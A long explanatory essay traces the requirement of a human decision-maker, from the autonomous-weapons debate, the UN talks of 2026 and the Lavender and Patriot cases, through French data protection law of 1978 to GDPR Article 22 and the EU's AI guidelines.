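# The requirement of a human decision-maker, from weapons policy to civilian law on automated decisions

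## The demand for human control of weapons and its known weaknesses

A human-decision requirement is a rule that a person must make, approve or be able to overturn a decision that a machine could make alone. Diplomats and armed forces have argued over such a rule for weapons since the early 2010s. Civilian law has similar rules. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people, such as the refusal of a loan, that software makes with no real human involvement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in uses such as hiring and policing. France already had a civilian rule of this kind in 1978, so the idea did not originate in the debate over weapons. Critics have been raising objections to the military requirement for more than a decade, and most of these objections apply equally to civilian decisions such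 as loan approvals.

Nuclear weapons are the oldest military example. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, and officers must then authenticate the order and turn the launch keys. By most accounts, even Perimeter, the Soviet system meant to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership, left the last step to officers in a bunker. The US Department of Defense promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control that decision. Conventional weapons raise a harder problem because they are used in many engagements, some lasting only seconds, while a nuclear launch is rare and decided by a head of state.

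### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop does nothing until a person acts, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can intervene. Both phrases come from military engineering, and they differ mostly in timing. Damien Cottier (2023), in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, counted at least 30 nations with defensive weapons that select and engage targets under human supervision. These weapons shoot at incoming rockets and missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. The supervisor knows the weapon's targeting criteria and can switch it off, but does not decide on individual targets. When nobody can intervene, the usual phrase is "out of the loop".

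### Two formulas

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and reissued it in 2023. Both versions require weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

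American officials told UN negotiators in 2018 that "appropriate" in this formula is a flexible word and that no single level of judgment fits every weapon and setting. "Judgment" also differs from control. A commander can exercise judgment in deciding when, where and why to send a weapon out, without approving any individual shot. The directive therefore does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, but it requires senior officials to give some of them an extra review before development and again before fielding. The text may soon change. Xinhua's Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relayed a Washington Post report that President Trump had signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days. By late September the government had published no new version.

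The rival formula is "meaningful human control", which means that a person's control over an attack must be real and not nominal. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, credit the British NGO Article 36 with putting it at the centre of the debate from 2013, although a writer on robotic warfare had used the phrase about a decade earlier. Article 36 wanted international law to require such control over each individual attack, which is much stricter than requiring judgment at some point before deployment. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for the NGO in 2016, based the demand on two premises. The first is that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise meaningful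 control.

The second premise explains the word "meaningful", since "human control" alone could include someone who only presses a button. The word also made the formula easy to accept. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that governments with little technical expertise could understand it, that its ambiguity let opposed delegations use the same term, and that they did not have to settle where automation ends and autonomy begins. The phrase later spread into civilian AI policy. It is still the standard demand in the weapons debate, as shown by the title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a November statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

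### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and circulated successive versions of a text. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

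The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats cut several safeguards from it on the last day. One was a requirement that humans review the targets an AI system selects, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also relays the Washington Post's reporting. According to Xinhua's Tan, the two delegations also removed a requirement that the systems work predictably and reliably. Each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the remaining text understated the progress made but was enough to open negotiations.

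At the treaty's review conference in November, seven countries proposed opening negotiations. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the final night. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and his account is partisan but specific. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. There is therefore no treaty on autonomous weapons, and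 no binding international text defines how much human control a weapon needs.

### Undefined standard

The diplomats' difficulty in agreeing on wording reflects disagreement about the idea itself. In 2018 the expert group agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that consensus stops there, because even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires. Governments are more willing to sign a formula that each can interpret in its own way, but that same freedom makes it impossible to show that a government has violated it.

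The disagreement is a wide one. On a reading that the two scholars associate with the Netherlands, commanders exercise control when they plan an attack, and the weapon may then run without restraint. That works tolerably for a target people have already identified. It fails for targets of opportunity, which the planners by definition did not know about, and it fails worst where civilians are present. The opposite reading would impose one strict procedure on every weapon, including the defensive systems that only work because nobody has to approve each shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose to give up the search for a single threshold. They adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and let the mission and the setting fix the level:

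| Level | Who does what | Loop | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects targets and starts any attack | In | Everywhere (default) |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | In | Everywhere (default) |
| 3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve before the attack | In | Targets that people mapped in advance, or structured battlefields where a person has confirmed that no civilians are present |
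| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can abort | On | Defence of occupied sites and vehicles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks from goals that people set beforehand | Out | Nowhere |

The scale is useful well beyond weapons because it separates three arrangements that are all called "in the loop". For example, choosing among options is a different task from approving or rejecting a single proposal. The scale is less convincing as a way out of the diplomatic deadlock, because states would have to agree on every exception to the default, and they have so far failed to agree on using the word "negotiate".

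### Nominal approval

Level 3 requires a person's approval, but an organisation can obtain that approval without giving the person the time, information and real possibility of saying no that would make the approval a decision. The more targets the machine proposes, the stronger the pressure to shorten each review.

The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. By their accounts, Lavender rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved it for general use, they said, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found the system right about 90 percent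 of the time. Officers mainly checked that the target was male, and one described spending about 20 seconds on each target and contributing "zero added-value as a human" apart from a stamp of approval.

At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours. If the 10 percent error rate held across the list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and confirming that a target is a man would catch almost none of these mistakes.

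The Israeli military rejected this description. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own directives.

The officers spoke anonymously, and the two sides disagree even about what the system was, but they agree that a person approved the targets. The military described what its analysts are required to do, and the officers described how long they spent doing it, so both descriptions can be true. Either account would satisfy a rule that requires only human approval. Distinguishing a real review from automatic approval would require other facts, such as how many minutes reviewers spent on each case and how often they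 refused.

### Deference to the machine

Even when a reviewer has authority and is trying to judge, human review can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists have studied this bias in experiments since the 1990s. Time pressure makes it worse because looking for contrary evidence takes longer than agreeing.

The standard military example is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. On 23 March the software of a battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew believed it was under attack and fired. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had had about one minute to decide. The crew had been trained to react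 quickly and trust the system, and the training had focused more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms. On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), that crew never gave an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched the missiles when the crew brought its launchers to readiness.

The first aircraft was lost with people in the loop and the second with people on the loop. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks. But in the 2003 war there were few Iraqi missiles, and coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so it was likely that even very rare misclassifications would eventually cause a Patriot to hit a friendly aircraft.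 The board recommended more operator involvement.

The Tornado shootdown is a less clear case of automation bias, in the strict sense, than its fame suggests. Automation bias involves trusting a system despite contrary evidence within reach, and this crew had little such evidence. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery had no direct data link to the wider air picture. More caution about trusting the software might not have saved the aircraft, but a second source of information might have. The case is at least as much evidence about the information reviewers need as about their psychology.

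Militaries move people from in the loop, where they approve each shot, to on the loop, where they supervise and can intervene, because events happen faster than people can react. For the same reason, supervisors will often be too slow to stop a wrong shot, and training cannot remove this problem.

### Blame without control

One reason for keeping a person in the decision is to have somebody answer for it. Britain told the UN expert group in 2018 that human control of its weapons guaranteed accountability for their use. Cottier argued similarly that a person who uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime is the perpetrator, and the weapon is a tool.

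Criminal liability for what an autonomous weapon does is hard to establish because, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, a conviction for an international crime requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. The commander can plead that the weapon behaved unpredictably, the programmer can plead that others chose where to use it, and the operator can plead that there was no time to intervene. All of these defences may be valid, in which case nobody is liable for an act that would have been a crime had a soldier done it.

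The opposite result is just as possible, and requiring a human decision makes it more likely. The operator who approved the strike is the last person in the chain and the easiest to find, so they can be blamed even if software, doctrine and staffing left them very little to decide. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". In the Tornado inquiry, the board listed the crew's training among the causes, but also the software's criteria for classifying missiles and the rules of engagement, neither of which the crew had written. Cottier proposes extending responsibility to designers, manufacturers and above all the state that uses the weapon. That may well be right, but it weakens the argument that a human at the console secures accountability, since most of the accountability would then lie elsewhere.

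### Escape from scope

A rule on autonomous weapons applies only to the weapons its definition covers, so a state that wants to avoid the rule can dispute the definition without opposing the rule itself. British doctrine of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any weapon of the time could meet that test, so a ban using the British definition would have covered almost nothing. A House of Lords committee called the definition out of step with the rest of the world. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement in Washington either on what the term means, even as the Pentagon adds AI to its weapons.

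The UN expert group's September 2026 report contains a definition that all parties accepted. It covers weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) argues that the agreement hides open questions. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded a weather station that merely feeds data to a missile battery. The final text requires only that the parts operate together. In a network where any of several sensors might find the target and any of several weapons might strike it, nobody can say in advance which combination is the weapon. Sari worries in part that the definition is too broad. Because it depends on what a system can do, a sensor or an analytical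 program might count as part of a weapon and need a legal review.

A government could equally choose a narrower reading. As the officers described it, Lavender only produced names; a person approved each one, and other people carried out the strike. On that reading, a human intervened, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, and twenty seconds of approval would be enough to take a system outside the rule. The clause on human review of AI-selected targets, which the American and Russian delegations had removed on the last day, would have covered such a system whether or not it counted as a weapon.

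## How a human decider entered data protection law, 1975 to 2016

The civilian rule began in France, in a dispute over an identity number. From 1970 INSEE, the national statistics institute, transferred its register of everyone born in the country to magnetic tape. The register gave each person a number, which most people knew as their social security number. INSEE called the project SAFARI, a French acronym for "automated system for administrative files and the register of individuals". In *Informatique & libertés*, Vitalis (1976) saw more danger in the number than in the register, because once every ministry filed people under the same number, officials could combine a person's school, military, medical, tax and employment records. INSEE had also worked in secret, which did not reassure the public.

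In March 1974 *Le Monde* ran the story under a headline that called SAFARI a hunt for the French. On 29 March the prime minister forbade new connections between the computer systems of different ministries, and the government then appointed a commission to propose safeguards. A much later report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, traces the data protection law of 1978 to these linked files and that commission.

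### What worried the commission

The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975), whose report is usually called the Tricot report after its rapporteur, Bernard Tricot, looked for harm that computers had already done to French liberties and found little. For instance, private agencies were advising employers on which workers to distrust, but they did not yet use computerised files. The commission was more worried about the future, because ministries and social security funds were planning files on tens of millions of people.

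The commission worried partly about error, and was alarmed by computers' reputation for not making mistakes. A program can detect a contradiction in its data, but not a false premise or a biased inference. Its results still carry authority, and whoever ordered them usually has an interest in invoking that authority. In one of the commission's examples, which could appear in a current textbook, a lender turns down a business owner after a calculation by a program the owner does not know, using data the owner could not check.

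Another concern was that computers sorted people into categories and kept the result, so a childhood illness or a bad year at school could follow someone for life. A committee that studied bank files for the commission asked whether bad customers should still have some chance of a fresh start.

The commission thought computers would be useful if people used them to prepare a decision and then "effectively" exercised their own judgement before making it. It thought that leaving the assessment of human situations entirely to the machine would be an abdication. It made an exception for decisions that are automatic in any case, and it regarded payroll as harmless because payroll applies precise rules to objective facts. The requirement that people effectively exercise their own judgement is close to the condition the NGO Article 36 set for weapons almost forty years later.

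The commission also wanted a serious examination by a human being before anyone acted on statistics about human behaviour. The health insurance system was already analysing doctors' prescriptions to profile their activity, and the commission pointed out that the same could be done to a court or a judge. But a court whose judgments are often overturned is not necessarily a bad court. The higher courts may have changed their minds, or the lower court may have tried a reading of the law that will later prevail.

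The commission also saw that a human decider might not be enough. By the mid-1970s planners were using computer models to study urban transport, river basins and new towns. A model produced detailed numerical results within minutes or hours. The official in charge usually could not examine how it worked and had only common sense with which to challenge it, so in practice the specialists who built the model gained much of the power to decide. If they had quietly built it to favour certain options, they were abusing that power. Such deference to the machine later emerged as one of the weaknesses of the military requirement. Adding an official would not have helped, since one was already in charge. The commission instead proposed that model builders disclose their data and reasoning, and that officials who relied on a model in decisions affecting liberties say so and answer questions from experts.

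None of the roughly twenty proposals in the commission's conclusion is a ban on decisions by machine alone. The commission wrote that it had drafted few rules of substance and preferred procedures. Its closest proposal to a ban was to give works councils a say when firms computerised personnel management, including any criteria for preparing layoffs. The discussions were to cover, among other things, how much would be automatic and how much would depend on case-by-case human assessment.

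The main volume also contains nothing about automated weapons or nuclear command, although France had had nuclear bombers on alert since 1964. The commission mentioned defence only in passing. It listed military applications among the uses of computing and exempted defence files from the right of access. It noted that people working on defence systems had been quick to see the danger of concentrating data in one place. It also wanted plans for putting some files, such as lists of specialists in arms manufacture, out of reach in an emergency. These remarks are about keeping files secret, not about whether a person or a machine should decide.

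### The law of 1978

The ban entered the text later, during drafting or in parliament. It appears in its final form in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977), which the upper house adopted on 17 November. The senators marked Article 3 as unchanged from the lower house's version but printed Article 2 in full, a sign that they had amended it. The definitive text of 21 December, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), has the same wording, which became law on 6 January 1978.

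Article 2 treated courts more strictly than everybody else. No court decision that involved an assessment of human conduct could rest on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality, so a judge could not use a computed profile even as one reason among several. An administrative or private decision of the same kind could not have such processing as its "sole basis", so a bank or a benefits office could use a profile if it also had another reason. A pension office that worked out payments from age and contributions could automate everything, since it assessed nobody's conduct.

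The article limits what a decision may rest on but does not require a human to make it. Under a literal reading, an office could comply by adding a second automatic test to the profile, such as an income limit. In 1978 a clerk would normally have supplied any grounds beyond the profile, and the Tricot report leaves little doubt that a human was meant to decide, but the lawmakers did not write that requirement into the article.

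The rule for courts deals with deference more directly. It keeps the machine's profile out of the grounds for the judgment instead of relying on judges to resist it, though a judge who has seen the profile may still be swayed by it and give other reasons. France has kept this rule. The Sénat's *Aperçu de l'amendement* (2022) reproduces an amendment from the 2018 debate on adapting French law to the GDPR that aligned the wording with the regulation and retained a separate rule for courts.

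Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when the results were used against them. It had no "sole basis" condition, so it also covered a loan applicant whose loan officer had considered a score along with other factors. The article matched the commission's wish that people be able to dispute the "truths" that come out of computers. The law also created an independent authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL). According to the CNIL's *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* (1980), it took office on 5 December 1978 and the law was fully in force from 1 January 1980.

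### From French law to Article 15

Portugal and Spain passed similar rules in the early 1990s. By then the European Commission had taken up the French one. In 1990 it proposed a directive to align the data protection laws of the member states, so that data could move freely between them, and its draft repeated the French sentence on administrative and private decisions almost word for word. It left out the sentence on courts. The wording then changed at each stage:

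| Text | Decisions it covers | What may not be the only basis |
|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978 (offices and firms) | Administrative or private decisions that assess human conduct | Automated processing that defines a profile or personality |
| Commission proposal, 1990 | The same | The same |
| Amended proposal, 1992 | Administrative or private decisions that adversely affect the person | Automated processing that defines a personality profile |
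| Directive 95/46/EC, Article 15, 1995 | Decisions with legal effects or other significant effects | Automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or performance at work |
| GDPR, Article 22, 2016 | Decisions with legal effects or similarly significant effects | Automated processing of any kind, including profiling |

The directive, the first European version of the human-decision requirement, did not apply to defence, state security or the state's activities in criminal law. The criminal-law exclusion may partly explain why the French rule on courts went no further, since a personality profile would matter most in criminal courts.

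In 1990 the Commission wanted people to be able to participate in decisions about them. It reasoned that powerful institutions kept extensive profiles of people, who would have no influence on decisions based on this "data shadow" alone. In the memorandum to its amended proposal of 1992, it gave another reason, warning that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software because it looks objective and incontrovertible, and so abdicate responsibility. The Tricot commission had raised a similar objection to leaving the judgement of people entirely to a machine.

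A ban on decisions made "solely" by machine does not address that second worry. Suppose a bank's software scores a loan application and recommends refusal. If the software also sends the refusal letter, the decision is solely automated and the ban applies. But if a loan officer is impressed by the score, overlooks a payslip that supports approval, and refuses the loan, the ban does not apply because a person took part. This is what the Commission feared. The ban even gives the bank a reason to employ such an officer, since doing so avoids the ban.

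The Commission seems to have noticed part of the problem. It explained in the same memorandum that the ban was aimed at users who strictly apply a system's results, and gave the example of an employer who rejects a job-seeker only because of a computerised psychological test. On this reading, the ban still applies to a bank whose officer passes on every score unexamined. This covers nominal approval, at least on paper, but not an officer who thinks about each case and trusts the score too much. The two kinds of officer are hard to tell apart from outside. The explanation was also not part of the directive, so a government could adopt a narrower reading of "solely".

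### Why Article 15 was little used

Lee Bygrave, a legal scholar in Oslo, gave the provision its first close reading in *Minding the Machine* (2001). He found that it applied only to decisions that had legal or significant effects and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate something about the person. An organisation could avoid the provision by escaping any one of these conditions, and "solely" was the easiest to escape. Bygrave still thought the provision significant in principle because it regulated a type of decision, while most data protection rules regulate the handling of data.

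Even when all the conditions held, a firm could still decide by machine in connection with a contract if it gave the person what they had asked for, or if it offered safeguards such as a chance to put their point of view. National law could allow automated decisions in other cases, also with safeguards.

Article 15 was also phrased as a right "not to be subject to" a decision, which let governments choose between an outright ban and a right that people had to claim. Britain chose the latter. Its Data Protection Act 1998 let people write to an organisation in advance and require it not to make decisions about them by machine alone. Those who had not done so had 21 days after learning of an automated decision to ask for a new decision. Few people write to a bank in advance about the software it might use. The Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà had foreseen this kind of failure in a 1974 paper for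 the OECD, which Vitalis quoted. He warned that a single person facing a large organisation can only lose, so a government could use controls exercised by individuals as an alibi.

German courts provide the clearest example of the narrow reading. A woman whose car finance had fallen through wanted to know how SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, had calculated her score. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice refused her the formula. It held that the German rule implementing Article 15 gave her no right to it, because the score only prepared a decision that the lender then made. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice took a broader view of credit scores under Article 22. In 2017 Isak Mendoza and Bygrave described Article 15 as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easy to circumvent.

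### What changed in Article 22

The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012. Its draft was the first in this line of texts to name a right to "obtain human intervention", as a possible safeguard where a firm makes automated decisions under a contract. Earlier texts had only implied a human role.

Parliament wanted to go further. Under its March 2014 position, profiling that leads to measures with legal or similarly significant effects could not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The position also required a human assessment and an explanation of the decision. "Predominantly" would have come much closer to addressing the worry of 1992, because it would have covered a loan officer who is present but follows the score. It would also have been hard to apply, because someone would have had to measure how much of a decision came from the machine. The final text of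 April 2016 went back to "solely".

As a regulation, the new law also binds organisations directly, without national laws in between. Article 22 no longer requires that the processing evaluate personal aspects, although it names profiling (the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person) as an example. It adds explicit consent as a third exception. Where a firm relies on consent or a contract, people can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Breaches can bring large fines. But Article 22 kept the condition that had made Article 15 so easy to avoid.

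### Why Europe and not the United States

The United States had the same computers and many of the same worries, but no general rule of this kind. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, attributes the difference to beliefs about automation. In her account, Europeans saw automated judgement as a threat to the dignity of the person being judged, so they gave that person a right to human involvement. American lawmakers saw computers as fairer and more objective than the people they replaced, and encouraged full automation.

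Credit law supports the American half of the comparison. Since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has let a lender's scoring system take an applicant's age into account if the system is statistically sound and does not count old age against the applicant. A lender who relies on a loan officer's judgement has less freedom to use age. Congress thus trusted a tested formula more than a person, whereas the Tricot commission distrusted the machine because of its reputation for objectivity. The contrast is not complete, because a 1988 American law on computer matching bars federal agencies from cutting benefits over a mismatch between two databases until they have independently verified the information and given the person a chance to contest it.

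The European half also needs a qualification, because dignity is less prominent in the French texts than in German law. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 1969 that the state would violate human dignity by registering and cataloguing a person's whole personality. The Tricot report hardly uses the word and argues mostly from error, fixed labels and the concentration of power. Article 1 of the 1978 French law comes closer when it forbids computing to harm "human identity". Dignity may well describe what these texts have in common, but most of the French commission's reasons don't depend on it.

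Jones has also criticised laws that focus on automation. She compares them with the engineering that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which designers automated a task to make an operator's work easier but made it harder. Jones argues that people and machines depend on each other in almost every system, and that humans will always be in the loop somewhere. If she is right, a rule that applies only when no human is involved will hardly ever apply.

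### What the dates settle

The right to a human decision is older than much of the literature suggests. The French parliament adopted the core of it in 1977, though *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) calls it novel and says European law embraced it in the GDPR. The French law came some 35 years before the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the campaign for meaningful human control by the campaign group Article 36. Article 22 of the GDPR does not descend from the weapons debate, because its wording can be traced from the French law through the 1990 proposal, and no weapons document is needed to explain any step. Even the phrase "human intervention" was in the Commission's draft ten months before the Pentagon issued its directive in November 2012.

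The dates do not rule out an older military influence. Armed forces had been automating air defence and nuclear warning since the 1950s, and ideas about who should act on a computer's advice could have reached French officials by many routes. The Tricot report shows no trace of this, but it is one document, and people do not always record where an idea came from. The dates also leave open the possibility that data protection influenced weapons policy, though similar wording alone would not prove it.

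Jones used the military phrase "human in the loop" in her title, but French and European lawmakers had not used it in four decades of writing such rules. For later civilian rules, the dates do not rule out influence from weapons policy. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, when the demand for human control of weapons was already well known, so the origin of its Article 14 is a separate question.

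## How the language of weapons control entered civilian AI policy

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, diplomats had been arguing about human control of weapons for seven years. Several of the groups that advised the Commission had followed the argument, and some of their phrases seem to come from it. They borrowed more in some documents than in others. An explicit citation is the best evidence of borrowing. A writer who worked on both subjects could also have carried an idea across. Shared wording is weaker evidence, because common phrases have many sources. A resemblance between two rules proves very little, since people with similar problems often arrive at similar answers.

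### The ethics statement of 2018

The strongest evidence is in the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*, published on 9 March 2018 by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The group wrote that the principle of meaningful human control had begun as a proposal to restrict future weapons, and cited the NGO Article 36 in a footnote. It took the principle to mean that humans "and not computers and their algorithms" should ultimately remain in control, and so be morally responsible.

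The group did not quite extend this principle to all AI. It used the phrase for weapons and self-driving cars, but not in any of the nine principles at the end of the statement, although two of them come close. Under autonomy, the group asked for human control over "autonomous" systems in general, and for enough transparency that users could intervene or switch a system off if they thought morality required it. Under human dignity, it argued that people must be able to intervene meaningfully in matters that concern human beings, because it is wrong to manage people like objects or data. The European Commission had given a similar reason for its data protection proposal in 1990. The group also observed that the software in autonomous weapons is not very different from that in many civilian systems, which would justify applying one principle to both.

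The group saw a "broad consensus" that meaningful human control is essential for moral responsibility. This overstated the agreement, since the United States was still defending its own formula and supporters of meaningful human control disagreed among themselves. The group conceded that the phrase still had to be defined, so civilian policy adopted it before anyone had settled what it meant. The group also repeated some of the existing criticism, asking whether people would end up in automated systems as moral "crumple zones".

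The statement's rapporteur was Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology. Nine days before the statement, he and a Delft colleague, Filippo Santoni de Sio, had published a philosophical account of meaningful human control. Their summary explains the weapons principle in nearly the same words as the statement, including the phrase "computers and their algorithms". The citation, the shared author and the similar wording are all evidence that the statement borrowed the principle directly from weapons policy.

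Others writing that month did not make this connection. AI for Humanity's *What are the Ethics of AI?* is a chapter of a report on AI strategy that the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani led for the French government. The chapter traces the rules on automated decisions to French data protection law and notes that Article 22 of the GDPR keeps their substance. It discusses autonomous weapons separately, noting that France started the UN discussion in 2013. France had been early in both debates, but the chapter does not use either to explain the other. Its civilian comparison for autonomous weapons is cars, which take over one driving task after another.

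### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their paper because policymakers and engineers had a principle but no detailed theory of what it meant. They built on work about free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that a person controls an action, in the sense that matters for responsibility, if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that the person has made their own. This holds even if the person could not have done otherwise. Applied to machines, the theory makes it much less important who presses the button, because an operator can press it without understanding the system, and a designer who never touches it may exercise control through the way they designed the system.

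The two philosophers set out two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Neither condition is specific to weapons, and the paper also discusses self-driving cars.

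Suppose a benefits office uses software that looks for fraud and recommends suspending payments. It flags a cleaner whose bank account shows a sudden jump in income because an employer paid two months of late wages at once. The office ought to care whether the cleaner was entitled to the benefit. If the software cannot tell late wages from new earnings, the fact that should change the result has no influence on it, and tracking fails. The theory judges the people and the software together, so a caseworker can correct the failure by checking the payslips and cancelling the suspension, but not by approving every recommendation.

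Tracing can be hard to satisfy even when many people are involved, because it requires at least one person who both understands how the software fails and sees themselves as answerable for the result. The caseworker knows that claimants will hold the office responsible, but not how often the software makes this mistake. An engineer at the supplier may know the error rate without ever having thought of answering to a claimant. The manager who bought the software may know neither. No one meets both requirements, so the office fails the condition. It could fix this by teaching the manager how the software fails and making that manager responsible for suspensions.

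The theory and Article 22 can thus lead to opposite conclusions. If a caseworker really considers each case but trusts the software too much, Article 22 does not apply, even if the arrangement fails both of the philosophers' conditions. A fully automatic pension calculation falls under Article 22 but might satisfy both conditions, provided that its rules are right and a competent official answers for them. The theory is better for finding out whether control is real, but it gives the cleaner no right to an explanation, a hearing or a new decision.

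The theory also leaves open whose reasons count. A ministry may want the software to cut spending, and the software may serve that aim perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that saving money is not the relevant moral reason in deciding what someone is entitled to. Somebody then has to decide which reasons are relevant, and people in disputes over benefits often disagree about that.

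### The expert group's guidelines

On the day the ethics group published its statement, three European commissioners announced that they would set up an expert group on AI. Its 52 members came from companies, universities and civil society. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published in December, cites the ethics group's nine principles. The final version followed in April 2019, and the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also names the ethics group's work as a basis for it. But these citations are for general ethical principles, and the experts did not credit weapons policy as the source of their requirement of human oversight.

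The draft used the phrase "meaningful human control" in its passage on autonomous weapons, where the experts backed a resolution that the European Parliament had passed that September. The resolution passed by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament defends ban on autonomous weapons systems*. Under the draft's separate requirement on oversight, systems with a greater effect on society needed more or earlier human intervention, and anyone using an AI system at work had to be allowed to depart from its recommendation.

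The experts also described five levels of autonomy, based on what the machine can do, from fixed responses to a stimulus to an understanding of rules and conventions. These were not taken from Noel Sharkey's five levels of control over weapons, which describe what the person does.

In the final version the experts dropped "meaningful human control" from the weapons passage and added three terms to the requirement on oversight:

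| Term | Usual meaning in the weapons debate | Meaning in the 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Nothing happens until a person acts | A person can intervene in every decision cycle |
| Human on the loop | The machine acts while a person watches and can intervene | A person can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitors its operation |
| Human in command | Not a standard term | People oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social effects, and decide when and how to use it |

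The loop terms match those of the weapons debate, but the experts changed their meanings. "In the loop" had meant that a human must act before anything happens. The experts used it to mean that a human can intervene, and added that in many cases this was neither possible nor desirable. They changed "on the loop" even more. Under the guidelines, a benefits office could call its staff "on the loop" if they had advised on the software's design and now read a monthly report on its errors, even if nobody in the office could stop a wrong suspension before it took effect. The experts placed the power to override a decision under "in command".

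Engineers also used "human in the loop" for simulators and machine learning long before 2019, so the label by itself does not prove that the term came from weapons policy. Some of the experts knew the weapons debate well. Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned against autonomous weapons, and Aimee van Wynsberghe had founded the Foundation for Responsible Robotics with Sharkey. They could have brought the terms with them, but their membership alone does not show that they did.

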